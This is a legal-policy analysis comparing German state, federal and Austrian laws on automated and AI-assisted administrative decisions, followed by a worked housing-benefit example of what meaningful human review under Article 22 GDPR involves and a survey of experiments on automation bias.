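| | Schleswig-Holstein, act of 2022 | Bavaria, draft of July 2026 | Federal migration bill, 2026 | Austria, § 18a AVG, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
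| Technology | "Data-driven" technology | AI and fully automatic devices | AI and other automated applications that support officials | Fully automated written decisions |
| Discretion | The state's version of § 35a excludes it from fully automated acts | Not mentioned | Officials decide | The government names fee notices and general subsidies as examples |
| Notice | Transparency duties for authorities | No new duty | No new duty | A label on the decision |
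| Route to a human | A special complaint, the *KI-Rüge* | No new right | Officials assess internet checks before deciding | Objection within two weeks, then a new decision by a human |
| Article 22 GDPR | Applies alongside the act | The government presents the draft as taking account of it | Not mentioned in the provisions | The government considers its requirements met |
| Status | Adopted in March 2022 | Submitted to the state parliament in July 2026 | Before the Bundestag in late November 2026 | Passed by the National Council in September 2026 |

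### Schleswig-Holstein

Schleswig-Holstein adopted its IT Deployment Act (*IT-Einsatz-Gesetz*, ITEG) two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The ITEG covers "data-driven information technologies" in public administration, a term meant for systems that learn from data. It distinguishes between systems that assist an official, systems that perform a task an official has delegated, and systems that decide autonomously.

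Its most unusual feature is the *KI-Rüge*, or AI complaint, which lets a person affected by a decision made with such technology ask for a human to review it. The applicant does not have to argue that the decision was "solely" automated, which is often the hardest point under Article 22, so someone whose caseworker merely followed a recommendation can also use it.

The AI Act now applies directly to many of the systems that a state law on AI regulates, so the state law's duties are arguably redundant where the AI Act also contains them. The complaint still adds a protection, because the AI Act contains no right to have a human re-examine a decision.

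The state's constitution also protects people who prefer to deal with authorities in other ways. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point to its Article 14, which guarantees digital basic services but requires equal treatment whichever means of communication someone chooses. An authority therefore could not handle online applications fairly while neglecting paper ones.

### Bavaria's general permission

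The Bayerische Staatsregierung's draft *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), an omnibus bill dated 15 July 2026, would add two sentences to Bavaria's administrative procedure act. A new sentence 3 in Article 10 would let authorities use AI and carry out procedures entirely by automatic devices, "subject to other requirements". A new sentence 3 in Article 35 would let a machine issue an administrative act on its own.

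Neither sentence mentions discretion or a margin of assessment. On their own, they would allow a program to decide on the café owner's tables, a trade licence or a school place. Unlike § 35a at the federal level, they would not require a further law permitting the particular procedure.

The explanatory memorandum narrows this somewhat. The other requirements can come from the constitution or EU law, and the Bavarian Digital Act (BayDiG) of 2022 continues to apply. That act requires authorities to check fully automatic devices regularly for expediency, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to accompany the use of AI with suitable control and legal protection measures. They may enforce a fully automated act immediately only if a statute authorises this. For instance, if a shop owner receives a fully automated order to remove a sign, the authority needs such a statute to declare the order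 enforceable while a court is still examining it.

These limits are useful, but none of them gives the shop owner a right to have an official intervene. The check for objectivity applies to the device as a whole, and "legal protection measures" could mean no more than the existing right to go to court.

The Bavarian government states that the new Article 35 takes account of Article 22(1) and (2)(b) GDPR. The article expressly permits automated decisions, but it lacks the right to human intervention that an authorising law has had to contain since the SCHUFA judgment. Referring to "other requirements" does not solve this, because the permission would then depend on EU law, which allows such decisions only if Bavarian law itself provides the safeguards.

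The gap matters more in Bavaria than elsewhere because the state has abolished the objection procedure for much of its administration. The café owner would often have to sue just to have a person consider the closed street. If the court found that the authority had not exercised its discretion, it would normally send the case back. An official would then decide it for the first time, after perhaps a year of litigation.

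The Bavarian government could reply that it has only written a general rule, and that authorities will choose suitable procedures. It describes the procedural act as open to new developments and the first sentence as a clarification. A general rule avoids the need to amend dozens of statutes whenever a new kind of software becomes available, but a permit office must then judge for itself whether the constitution allows a program to decide. Decisions that are essential to fundamental rights belong to parliament, so a court might not accept such a broad permission for all of them.

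Another amendment in the same draft would allow authorities in permit procedures to limit their examination of third parties' objections to facts stated in sufficient detail. This would affect people like the neighbour in the wheelchair. The government argues that unlimited investigation ties up too much staff. If the procedure is also automated, a program could ignore a short, vague objection that an official would have answered with a phone call.

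### AI in the federal migration administration

The federal bill goes less far in letting AI decide, but further in its use of data. The cabinet approved the use of AI in asylum and visa procedures, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026), published on 29 July. The bill reached parliament as document 21/8275. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) gives its aim as greater use of AI in this field. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) is the text sent in August to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The bill would amend the Asylum Act and the Residence Act to create three powers.

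Authorities could use applicants' personal data to train, validate and test AI systems and simpler programs. They could also use sensitive data, subject to the protective measures in the Federal Data Protection Act. According to the memorandum, a system should learn the conditions for deciding on an asylum application, which statements satisfy them and how to verify the evidence. The government considers real names and birth dates necessary in some cases, because a name can indicate someone's regional or social origin and religion.

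They could also analyse completed procedures to find general patterns, which the bill calls procedural monitoring. For example, the memorandum says they could check whether applications from people with certain characteristics fail particularly often, or whether applicants with fake degrees from a certain university tend to seek the same residence permit. The authority may not use the results for profiling.

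Finally, authorities could compare an applicant's statements with publicly accessible online information, including social media. They would need specific facts that cast doubt on a statement relevant to the decision, and could not use biometric data. Officials would always have to assess the results manually and, if necessary, verify them. The memorandum cites the risk of mistaken matches, algorithmic bias and incomplete data as the reason for this manual assessment.

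The government emphasises that officials remain fully responsible for every decision. The bill does not permit fully automated administrative acts, so § 35a would still rule them out in residence law. This safeguard is important because many asylum decisions leave officials no discretion, so the usual ban on fully automating discretionary decisions would not cover them.

The promise is harder to reconcile with how the powers would work together. According to the memorandum, findings from the monitoring are expected to influence how closely officials examine future applications, and past experience with documents from certain regions may be a reason to doubt a new document. Such doubt can justify an internet check. Suppose the monitoring shows that many diplomas from one university were fake. A nurse with a genuine diploma from that university will then face closer scrutiny, even though no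 computer has assessed her personally. Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, observe that this looks like sorting applications into simple ones and ones that need a closer look.

The ban on profiling does not fully prevent this. If an official reads in a report that applicants with certain names often give a false origin, and becomes more sceptical of the next applicant with such a name, that is not profiling, because no automated system has evaluated that applicant. It can be sensible to check suspicious diplomas more closely, but checking applicants more closely because of their names comes close to discrimination, which the bill prohibits only in the algorithm itself.

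The government also describes the monitoring using the language of the AI Act's exemption for systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions. This description is plausible as long as the analysis covers only closed cases. But the more the analysis determines who receives closer scrutiny, the harder it will be to argue that it does not influence human assessments.

The bill also raises concerns under the 2023 police data judgment, because its list of permitted analyses closely resembles the Hessian police provision. Both include the search for connections between people, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and things. The interference is probably less serious than in the police case, because the bill's monitoring is meant to produce general findings and cannot be used to target a particular person. But the monitoring requires no suspicion and can cover everyone who has applied.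 The bill's only special rules for learning systems are the ban on discriminatory algorithms and the duty to train staff.

The bill's provisions do not mention Article 22 GDPR, which is understandable if officials really make the decisions. But if they almost always follow a system's recommendation, Article 22 may apply under the SCHUFA judgment, and the bill contains no right to human intervention. The bill requires the authority to document each internet check and its result, but not to show them to the applicant. An applicant whom the program has confused with a namesake could often clear up the mistake in a sentence if she knew about it.

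Critics mainly object to how much the bill leaves open. *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* (Welfens, Flesch and Quante, 2026) describes it as a broad legal basis that the cabinet approved quietly. *Lieber schlecht als recht* (Priebe and Känner, 2026) accepts that migration authorities lack resources but argues that the bill does not provide the legally secure and data protection-compliant framework it promises. The refugee organisation PRO ASYL asked the interior ministry to withdraw its earlier draft and called for independent checks of each planned use of AI before it begins. It cited Dutch software that rates visa applications by factors including nationality and gender.

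The government replies that there is no workable alternative, because applications are increasing and it lacks the money and qualified staff to handle them. It plans to evaluate the systems at least every five years once they are running. The staff shortage is a good argument for software that translates or sorts documents, but a weaker one for relying on manual assessment as the main safeguard, since the same overworked officials would have to do it. Five years is also a long time to wait before evaluating a system that might wrongly reject people, and PRO ASYL's proposal would reveal some problems before they harm anyone.

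The procedure attracted criticism too. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a data protection association, noted in its *DVD-Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines KIMVG* (2026) how little time the ministry had given it to comment. The government states in its memorandum that it did not need to involve interest groups because the law has no external effect. That reasoning is hard to accept, since the law lets an authority search the internet for information about applicants.

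### Austria's § 18a AVG

Austria has chosen a general permission for automated decisions, with a clearer route to a human. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the directly elected chamber of parliament, amended the General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG). *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026), a report by the parliamentary press service, mentions fully automated written decisions, chatbots that help people file applications, and "no-stop procedures", in which an authority grants a benefit without an application.

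An authority must label a fully automated decision as such. If the recipient objects within two weeks, the decision ceases to have effect and a human makes a new one. The recipient does not have to persuade a reviewer that the program was wrong, at least as the Social Democrat Muna Duzdar described the rule in the debate. This goes further than Article 22(3) GDPR, which does not specify what happens to the original decision during the review. However, the deadline is shorter than the usual month for an objection in Germany.

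In the impact assessment that the Austrian Parliament published with the bill, the government says the amendment meets the requirements of Article 22, although the document's cover sheet places the new rules outside the scope of EU law. The government has a good case on human intervention, because the right to a human decision is part of the general procedural law and applies without a further statute. Whether a general permission is specific enough depends on how clearly authorities must define the decisions they automate.

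This was also the main point of dispute in parliament. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that the responsible authority, not parliament, would decide where to use automation. Markus Tschank of the right-wing FPÖ called the amendment an advance authorisation for AI decisions without clearly defined limits. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied that there would be clear limits and gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Yet authorities often have some freedom in awarding subsidies.

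The lack of a data protection impact assessment supports part of the criticism. The government did not carry one out for the amendment because, in its view, the risk depends on data that other laws make available, and no assessment is possible before someone decides which matters to automate. This reasoning is sound, since a parking fee and a disability benefit involve very different risks. But parliament therefore approved the permission before anyone had examined the risks of using it for a particular decision.

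Members of the governing parties assured parliament that no decision would simply be left to AI and that the aim was to automate the processing of existing data. The independent member Veit Dengler found the amendment too unclear on this point and wanted it to distinguish generative AI from other automation. Restricting the law to fixed-rule programs would have addressed much of the concern about traceability, but it would also have excluded systems that can read a letter, which are the most likely to detect that an applicant's case is unusual.

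Zorba also criticised a power that lets the authority annul an automated decision within two months if it suspects an error. A family could plan around a subsidy and then lose it. But the power helps people who received too little, because the authority can correct a faulty program's decisions without waiting for each recipient to object. This is particularly useful in no-stop procedures, where a parent who never filed an application may not know which facts the authority used to calculate the family allowance.

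## What a human review must consist of

Under Austria's new § 18a AVG, a human makes a new decision once the recipient of an automated one objects. Article 22(3) GDPR does not describe what the human has to do. Levitina (2024) finds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act deals adequately with the quality of human oversight.

Regulators have filled much of this gap with guidance. The Article 29 Working Party set the basic standard in its guidelines of February 2018, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the data subject adds.

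Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator's guidance, is more detailed. It mainly concerns human involvement before a decision, which determines whether the decision is "solely" automated. The regulator considers the same points relevant to a review afterwards, but did not write the guidance for that purpose. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some organisations asked about such reviews during the consultation on the March 2025 draft. The final version of 23 July 2025 still covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's internal rules, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

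*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is mainly about people who supervise a system while it is running and does not interpret the law. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) helps EU institutions assess themselves but is not a test of legal compliance. None of this guidance binds a court.

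### A refusal based on the wrong income

Suppose a woman who works part-time in a bakery applies to her city for housing benefit (*Wohngeld*) for herself and her son. She earns €1,450 a month and uploads her March payslip, which also shows her total earnings since January, €4,350. Her employer has changed its payroll software, and the payslip now shows this total where the monthly figure used to be. The city's program takes €4,350 as her monthly income and refuses the benefit without any official seeing the case. The notice reaches her on 6 May and says only that her household's income is above the limit.

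The city relies on § 31a SGB X as its authorising law. Her right to human intervention therefore depends on the SCHUFA judgment. If she asks for human intervention, the following steps should take place.

| Step | Text of the law | Courts | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a program decided | Articles 13 to 15 GDPR, but not necessarily in the decision itself | – | Inform the person when delivering the decision |
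| A usable way to ask | Article 12(2) GDPR: the controller must facilitate requests | – | A link, a named contact and a timescale |
| A competent reviewer with authority | Article 22(3) requires a human on the controller's side, but does not mention competence | The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered qualifications when deciding whether Uber's decisions were solely automated | The 2018 guidelines, the Dutch regulator and the EDPS |
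| All relevant data and the person's account | Article 22(3): a right to express a point of view | – | The reviewer considers both |
| A fresh judgment | Article 22(3): a right to contest; German law: a full re-examination after an objection | The Court of Justice requires individual re-examination of air passenger matches | A thorough assessment |
| A reasoned answer | GDPR: reasons if the controller takes no action; German law: reasons for rejecting an objection | – | Reviewers explain departures from the program's result |
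| A record | A general duty to demonstrate compliance | The Court of Justice repeated this duty in SCHUFA | Decision logs and a record of every override |
| Correction of the system | Accuracy of the person's data | SCHUFA: the authorising law must require precautions against errors | Analysis of the underlying cause |

The law's text is clearer about what the affected person may do than about what the reviewer must do. An authority has to rely mainly on guidance to determine what competence the reviewer needs and how to carry out the review.

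### Finding out and asking

Articles 13 and 14 GDPR require the city to tell the woman that it makes automated decisions, how they work in principle and what they could mean for her. It can do this in a privacy statement that she clicks past when she applies. The GDPR does not expressly require the refusal itself to mention the program. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) has advised that the person concerned must always be able to recognise an automated decision as such, and the Working Party suggested putting a link to the appeals process next to the decision.

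The guidance is more useful here than the duty as written in the text, because many people do not know about the right. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five were unaware of it. German notices normally have to explain how to object, so the city would only have to add one sentence.

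To make the request easy, the city should offer a way to reach a person. A chatbot that only repeats the income limit does not do this. The Working Party also recommended a named contact and an agreed timescale for the review. The woman does not have to cite Article 22. She can simply say, "That is not my income, please have someone look at it."

### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires

To contest the refusal effectively, she has to know which of her data led to it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, and a court confirmed that the company had not provided enough information. But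 the City of Vienna, which had to enforce this, thought the company had done enough. The customer sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what Article 15(1)(h) GDPR requires.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

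The Court based this on the purpose of the right to information, which in automated decisions is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the result under Article 22(3). Without an explanation, they can only say that they disagree. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender's program had rejected him and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Before he learned this, he could not have argued that the decision was discriminatory.

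The housing benefit case shows why a formula is a poor explanation. Under § 19 of the Housing Benefit Act (*Wohngeldgesetz*), the monthly benefit before rounding is:

1.15 × (M − (a + b × M + c × Y) × Y)

M is the rent that counts towards the benefit, Y is the household's monthly income after certain deductions, and a, b and c are fixed values for each household size. The city could send the woman this formula, but it would not show her the mistake, because the program applied the correct formula to a wrong value of Y. She needs to know which income the program used and where it found the figure. A useful answer would be: "We took €4,350 from your March payslip as your monthly income. With €1,450, you would have received about €310 a month." She would see the mistake at once, and she would have seen it without asking if the city had stated the figure in its reasons for the refusal.

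The Dutch regulator published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes between a general explanation, which the organisation must provide proactively, and a specific one, which the person can request. The specific explanation includes the personal data used, the weight of each factor and intermediate results such as scores. The regulator planned to publish the guidance later that year, according to CPDP's announcement of a workshop on the draft, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

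Some trained systems cannot meet this standard. In the draft, the regulator finds no technique that explains the most opaque models well enough for automated decisions, and tells organisations to check whether they can explain a model's results before using it. It also rejects asking a language model to explain itself, because the answer describes a plausible route to the result rather than how the model produced it. An authority that saves money by buying an opaque system may therefore be unable to defend its refusals.

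### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to reveal more because it considered its method a trade secret. The Court held that a controller may still make such a claim, but must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person receives. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as the Austrian data protection act had done.

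The claimant in the German SCHUFA case of 2014 failed to obtain the weightings behind her score. A company can still argue that its weightings are secret, but it can no longer be the only one to judge that claim. A person in her position might still not see the weightings, but the regulator or judge can check whether the explanation she receives is accurate.

Public authorities have few trade secrets of their own, but their software suppliers may claim some. When a city buys a system, it should therefore secure the right to disclose the necessary information, because it remains the controller and has to answer the request. In the housing benefit case, the supplier's secrets should not matter, because the woman only needs to know which number the software used, not how it recognises digits on a payslip.

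Authorities may also fear that people will adapt their applications if they know the criteria. The Dutch draft allows an organisation to limit its explanation where there is a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation, but this risk never justifies giving no explanation. The organisation must tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why.

### A reviewer who can change the result

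The city then has to assign the case to a suitable employee. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, expects reviewers to understand the decision itself and, in general terms, how the program reaches its results. It also asks organisations whether their reviewers could make the decision without the program. A housing benefit reviewer, for example, must know what counts as income and that the program extracts it from uploaded payslips. If no single employee knows enough about both the law and the technology, the authority suggests using a team.

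The reviewer must have both the formal authority and the practical means to change the result. The regulator describes a manager who receives a warning about an employee's poor performance and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. The same could happen in the city's office if the reviewer can read the extracted income but has to wait six weeks for the IT department to change it. The regulator also notes that harsh punishment for mistakes can discourage assessors from using their authority.

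The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system and "fitting intentions", which means trying to prevent harm to the people affected. A competent reviewer whose department has a savings target may meet the first three conditions and still look for reasons to uphold refusals.

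Neither the GDPR nor the 2018 guidelines require a reviewer from another department. This matters less than in an ordinary complaint, because no colleague has a first decision to defend. But a reviewer from the team that introduced the program may be reluctant to find fault with it. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. Taken literally, that would mean two officials for every contested housing benefit refusal. The EDPS also wants oversight to be proportionate to the risk, so a second reviewer makes more sense where the first would uphold a refusal that could lead to someone losing their home.

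Reviewers also need enough time. An authority that plans five minutes per review effectively leaves them no time to open the attachments. The Dutch regulator does not recommend a fixed number of minutes because cases differ, but it warns against daily targets. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift.

### A sham review and a real one

In a sham review, a caseworker opens the woman's file on 20 May. His screen shows the income limit for a household of two, an income of €4,350 and the word "refused" in a red field. He recalculates the benefit from these figures, gets the same result and confirms the refusal after four minutes. The city informs her in writing that an employee has reviewed the decision and found it correct.

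This caseworker knows the law, has the power to grant the benefit and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but he fails the Working Party's standard because he does not consider all the relevant data. He checked the program's calculation using the program's own income figure, although the woman's letter said she earned much less and he could have opened her payslip with one click.

In a real review, the caseworker starts with the letter and the payslip. He writes down the income himself, notices the heading "January to March" above the €4,350 and asks her for the February payslip to confirm. He does not ask for a year of bank statements he does not need. The Dutch regulator points out that extra requests for information can be a burden, and the GDPR's principle of data minimisation also applies to reviewers. He then checks the rent and household size, calculates a benefit of €310 and replaces the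 refusal with a grant.

A review can be real without changing the outcome. If the woman had earned €4,350 a month, the same careful examination would have confirmed the refusal, but she would still have received a human judgment, which is all that Article 22(3) promises.

More information from the program would not necessarily have helped the first caseworker. The EDPS recommends displaying confidence scores, which indicate how certain a system is of its result. Here the software might have reported 99% confidence because it read every digit correctly, even though it misinterpreted the number. The caseworker could easily have taken that score as confirmation of the income figure.

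### Should the reviewer see the machine's result first?

The GDPR does not regulate the order in which a reviewer sees information. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns of anchoring, the tendency to judge everything by the first piece of information one receives. It suggests having assessors decide some cases before the program does and comparing the results, a method known as cognitive forcing. The EDPS proposes that operators record their own judgment first if the matter is not urgent.

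Judging the case independently of the program is harder in a review than in an original decision. The woman is contesting a refusal, so the caseworker knows the outcome before he opens the file. The city can still hide the program's intermediate results, such as the extracted income, until he has entered his own. If the two figures differ, the comparison shows where the program went wrong.

This may waste time when the person has already identified the mistake. If she writes that the program has confused her monthly pay with her earnings since January, the caseworker can check this directly. But people often do not know what went wrong, and their first guess may be wrong. A sensible rule would let reviewers see the program's figures only after they have assessed the original documents, without making them repeat parts of the calculation that nobody disputes. They need to see the figures eventually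 to explain the error and have it corrected.

### The answer, the record and other people's cases

The woman needs detailed reasons mainly if the caseworker upholds the refusal. The GDPR does not clearly entitle her to them. Article 12(4) requires reasons if a controller takes no action on a request, but a city that has carried out a review can say that it has taken action. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", which could refer to the human's assessment or to the program's. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned the explanation of an automated result, not of a human review. German law is clearer because an authority must give reasons for rejecting an objection.

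The reviewer's reasons should respond to what the person wrote. "Your February payslip also shows €4,350 for one month" gives them something to dispute, but "We have checked your income" does not. The Dutch draft on explanations cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear.

The city should also record who reviewed the case, which documents they examined and why they reached their result. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override. The final Dutch guidance also lists override rates among the figures organisations should monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert. But recording only overrides would miss the sham review, because that caseworker agreed with the program. The city would need to examine a sample of confirmed refusals too. In its checklist, the EDPS gives a sample of 10% of the decision logs as an example and calls for it to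 include both positive and negative outcomes.

The record can also help other applicants. Suppose 40 other employees of the bakery chain have applied for housing benefit since the payroll change. Correcting the woman's income does nothing for them, and the program will misread the next payslip as well. Article 16 GDPR gives her a right to have her own data corrected, but the city's general duty to process accurate data covers everyone. The EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause after a failure, which here is the new payslip layout. The city could then stop the program from reading payslips with that layout until someone has fixed it.

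Under § 44 SGB X, German social law generally requires an office to withdraw a refusal based on incorrect facts, even after the deadline for an objection, although back payments are limited. The provision does not clearly oblige the city to search its files for similar cases. But once the city knows that a particular employer's payslips caused the error, it can find the affected households with a simple query, and it would be hard to justify waiting for each of them to complain.

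The analysis should include the review process. If the city only reprimands the caseworker who spent four minutes on the file, his successor will face the same screen and the same workload. The EDPS warns against scapegoating overseers in this way. It also states in the checklist that a system that often needs human correction should not be used until someone fixes the underlying problem.

### The GDPR request and the objection side by side

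On 8 May the woman sends the city a letter in which she objects to the refusal and makes a request under the GDPR. She can do both in one letter, but the objection and the request follow different rules.

| | GDPR request | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks for | An explanation, correction of the income figure and a human review | A new decision on the benefit |
| Her deadline | None | 6 June |
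| The city's deadline | 8 June, or 8 August if the request is complex | None fixed, but from 8 August she can normally sue for failure to decide |
| Who answers | The city, as controller | The city first; if it does not grant the objection, usually the next higher authority |
| Result | Information, corrected data and a re-examination | A grant or a reasoned rejection |
| Next step if she fails | A complaint to the data protection authority, or court action | Court action over the benefit |

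If the woman had asked for an explanation on 8 May and waited for the answer before objecting, the city could have replied on 8 June, within its own deadline but two days after her time to object had run out. An objection is valid without reasons, so she should object immediately and add her reasons when she has the explanation.

She benefits from using both routes. If she only objects, the city might grant the benefit but leave €4,350 in its database, where the program could retrieve it again when she applies for renewal. If she only has her data corrected, the refusal remains in force, because correcting a figure does not automatically change the administrative act based on it. The GDPR also requires the city to pass the correction on to anyone to whom it disclosed the wrong figure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

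The caseworker who decides on the objection can also carry out the human review required by the GDPR request, so no colleague needs to repeat his work. The city should still answer the two requests separately where they differ. A letter that only announces the new benefit does not explain how the program processed her data, and the data protection officer's explanation cannot replace a decision on the objection.

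### How long the review may take

Article 12(3) GDPR requires the controller to tell the person within one month what action it has taken on a request under Articles 15 to 22. The controller can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests, but must tell the person about the extension within the first month. The deadline clearly covers the explanation, but it is less clear whether it covers the review.

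The city could argue that assigning the case to a caseworker counts as taking action, so a letter saying "we are looking into it" would meet the deadline. But that would leave the deadline with little value, since people ask for human intervention to obtain a result. The city's second argument is stronger. Where a law authorises the decision, the right to human review comes from the safeguards in that law, so the request is arguably not one "under" Article 22. A national court might still apply the one-month period, or it might consider the time limits of the objection procedure sufficient. No ruling discussed here settles the point. An authority can avoid the dispute by deciding within a month.

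A careful review can still come too late for the woman, whose rent is due on 1 June. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal, and she would receive no money from the suspensive effect of her objection. The city may make advance payments if a claimant is entitled to a benefit and only the amount is uncertain, but it will deny that she is entitled as long as it relies on the wrong income. In an emergency, she can ask the administrative court for an interim order.

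Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can also demand under Article 18 GDPR that the controller restrict the use of that data while checking it. The city could then store the €4,350 figure but, with some exceptions, could not use it for anything else, such as demanding repayment of an earlier benefit. The restriction does not suspend the refusal itself.

The law therefore treats an urgent case much like any other, so the city has to organise its own work to handle urgent cases faster. It could review contested refusals of subsistence benefits first, or call the claimant on the day her objection arrives, which would probably have solved this case in ten minutes.

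### Can a second program carry out the review?

The city might prefer to send the woman's letter to a second program. A current language model could read the letter, compare it with the payslip and detect the heading above the €4,350. It might do this more reliably than a tired caseworker with 60 files on his desk, and it would answer within seconds.

If a second program upholds the refusal, its check does not count as the human intervention that the SCHUFA judgment requires, even if it is accurate. The second program can also repeat the first one's mistake, especially if both use the same software to read documents.

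If the second program does grant the benefit, the woman gets what she wanted on 8 May instead of waiting for weeks, and few people would insist that a human confirm a decision in their favour. The new decision is also automated, so the safeguards apply again if, for example, she considers the amount too low. The city should also tell her that she can still have an official examine the case. If the program grants only €200 and the city treats her complaint as settled, she has not yet received a human review.

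A program can also help the official without replacing him. It could highlight the line of the payslip that contradicts the extracted income, and he would then check the document himself. This becomes risky if the program recommends upholding the refusal and he merely agrees. The review would then have the same problem as the original decision, and under the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment the recommendation might itself be a new automated decision. The EDPS cites a proposal by Laux that institutions disclose whether their human oversight itself relies on AI, and with what data and methods. One sentence in the reply would be enough to tell the woman whether an official had read her payslip or only the program's assessment of it.

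## Does human review correct errors? Experiments and public-sector cases

Human review corrects a wrong decision only if the reviewer notices the program's mistake. It can also do harm if the reviewer changes a correct result. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded from the research that people mostly cannot tell right results from wrong ones.

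### Green's critique

Green collected 41 policy documents on human involvement in government algorithms, including the GDPR and the draft AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about an individual result, so the criticism of such oversight also applies to the human intervention in Article 22(3) GDPR.

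The research that Green reviews found that people sometimes trusted automated systems too much and sometimes overrode them wrongly. Police officers in London who supervised a live facial recognition system thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode programs that estimate a defendant's risk before trial, frequently to detain people whom the program recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the systems' recommendations did not solve the problem, and in some experiments they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

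Green argues that if people cannot catch errors, a law that requires human involvement makes a faulty system look safe. The official who missed the error then takes the blame for a system that the agency's leaders chose. The right to human intervention is also weak because the person already harmed by the decision must request it. Many people lack the knowledge or means to do so, and the remedy may come late.

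This last criticism applies no matter how good the reviewers are. Green's claim that a review on request is unlikely to produce better decisions is less certain, because it relies on research on people who receive a prediction while making a decision. A caseworker who reviews a housing benefit refusal also has a letter in which the applicant may explain exactly what went wrong.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

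Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias as a danger, but experiments do not always find it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people confirmed this. In the second experiment, however, participants followed a negative prediction more readily if it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

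The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade. The experiments also don't show whether people trust machines too much, because they compared trust in machines with trust in human experts, and people may trust both too much.

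In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied what happens when an AI's advice discriminates. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which players could return or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained programs to predict from personal details who had done well.

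In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two of these "applicants". They earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. One group decided without a program. Another used a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" program that included both and rated men and Germans higher. The researchers warned users of the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

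Participants followed the generic program as often as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still influenced their choices. Participants who decided alone favoured women, whereas those advised by the generic program favoured men. With the fair program, gender no longer made a difference, but the bias by nationality remained.

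The participants lost much of the benefit of the program's accuracy and still adopted some of its bias. This suggests that an authority cannot improve reviews simply by telling officials to disagree with the program more often. Summarizing the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, the participants were not public officials, and they judged strangers by six characteristics, without reading a file or talking to them.

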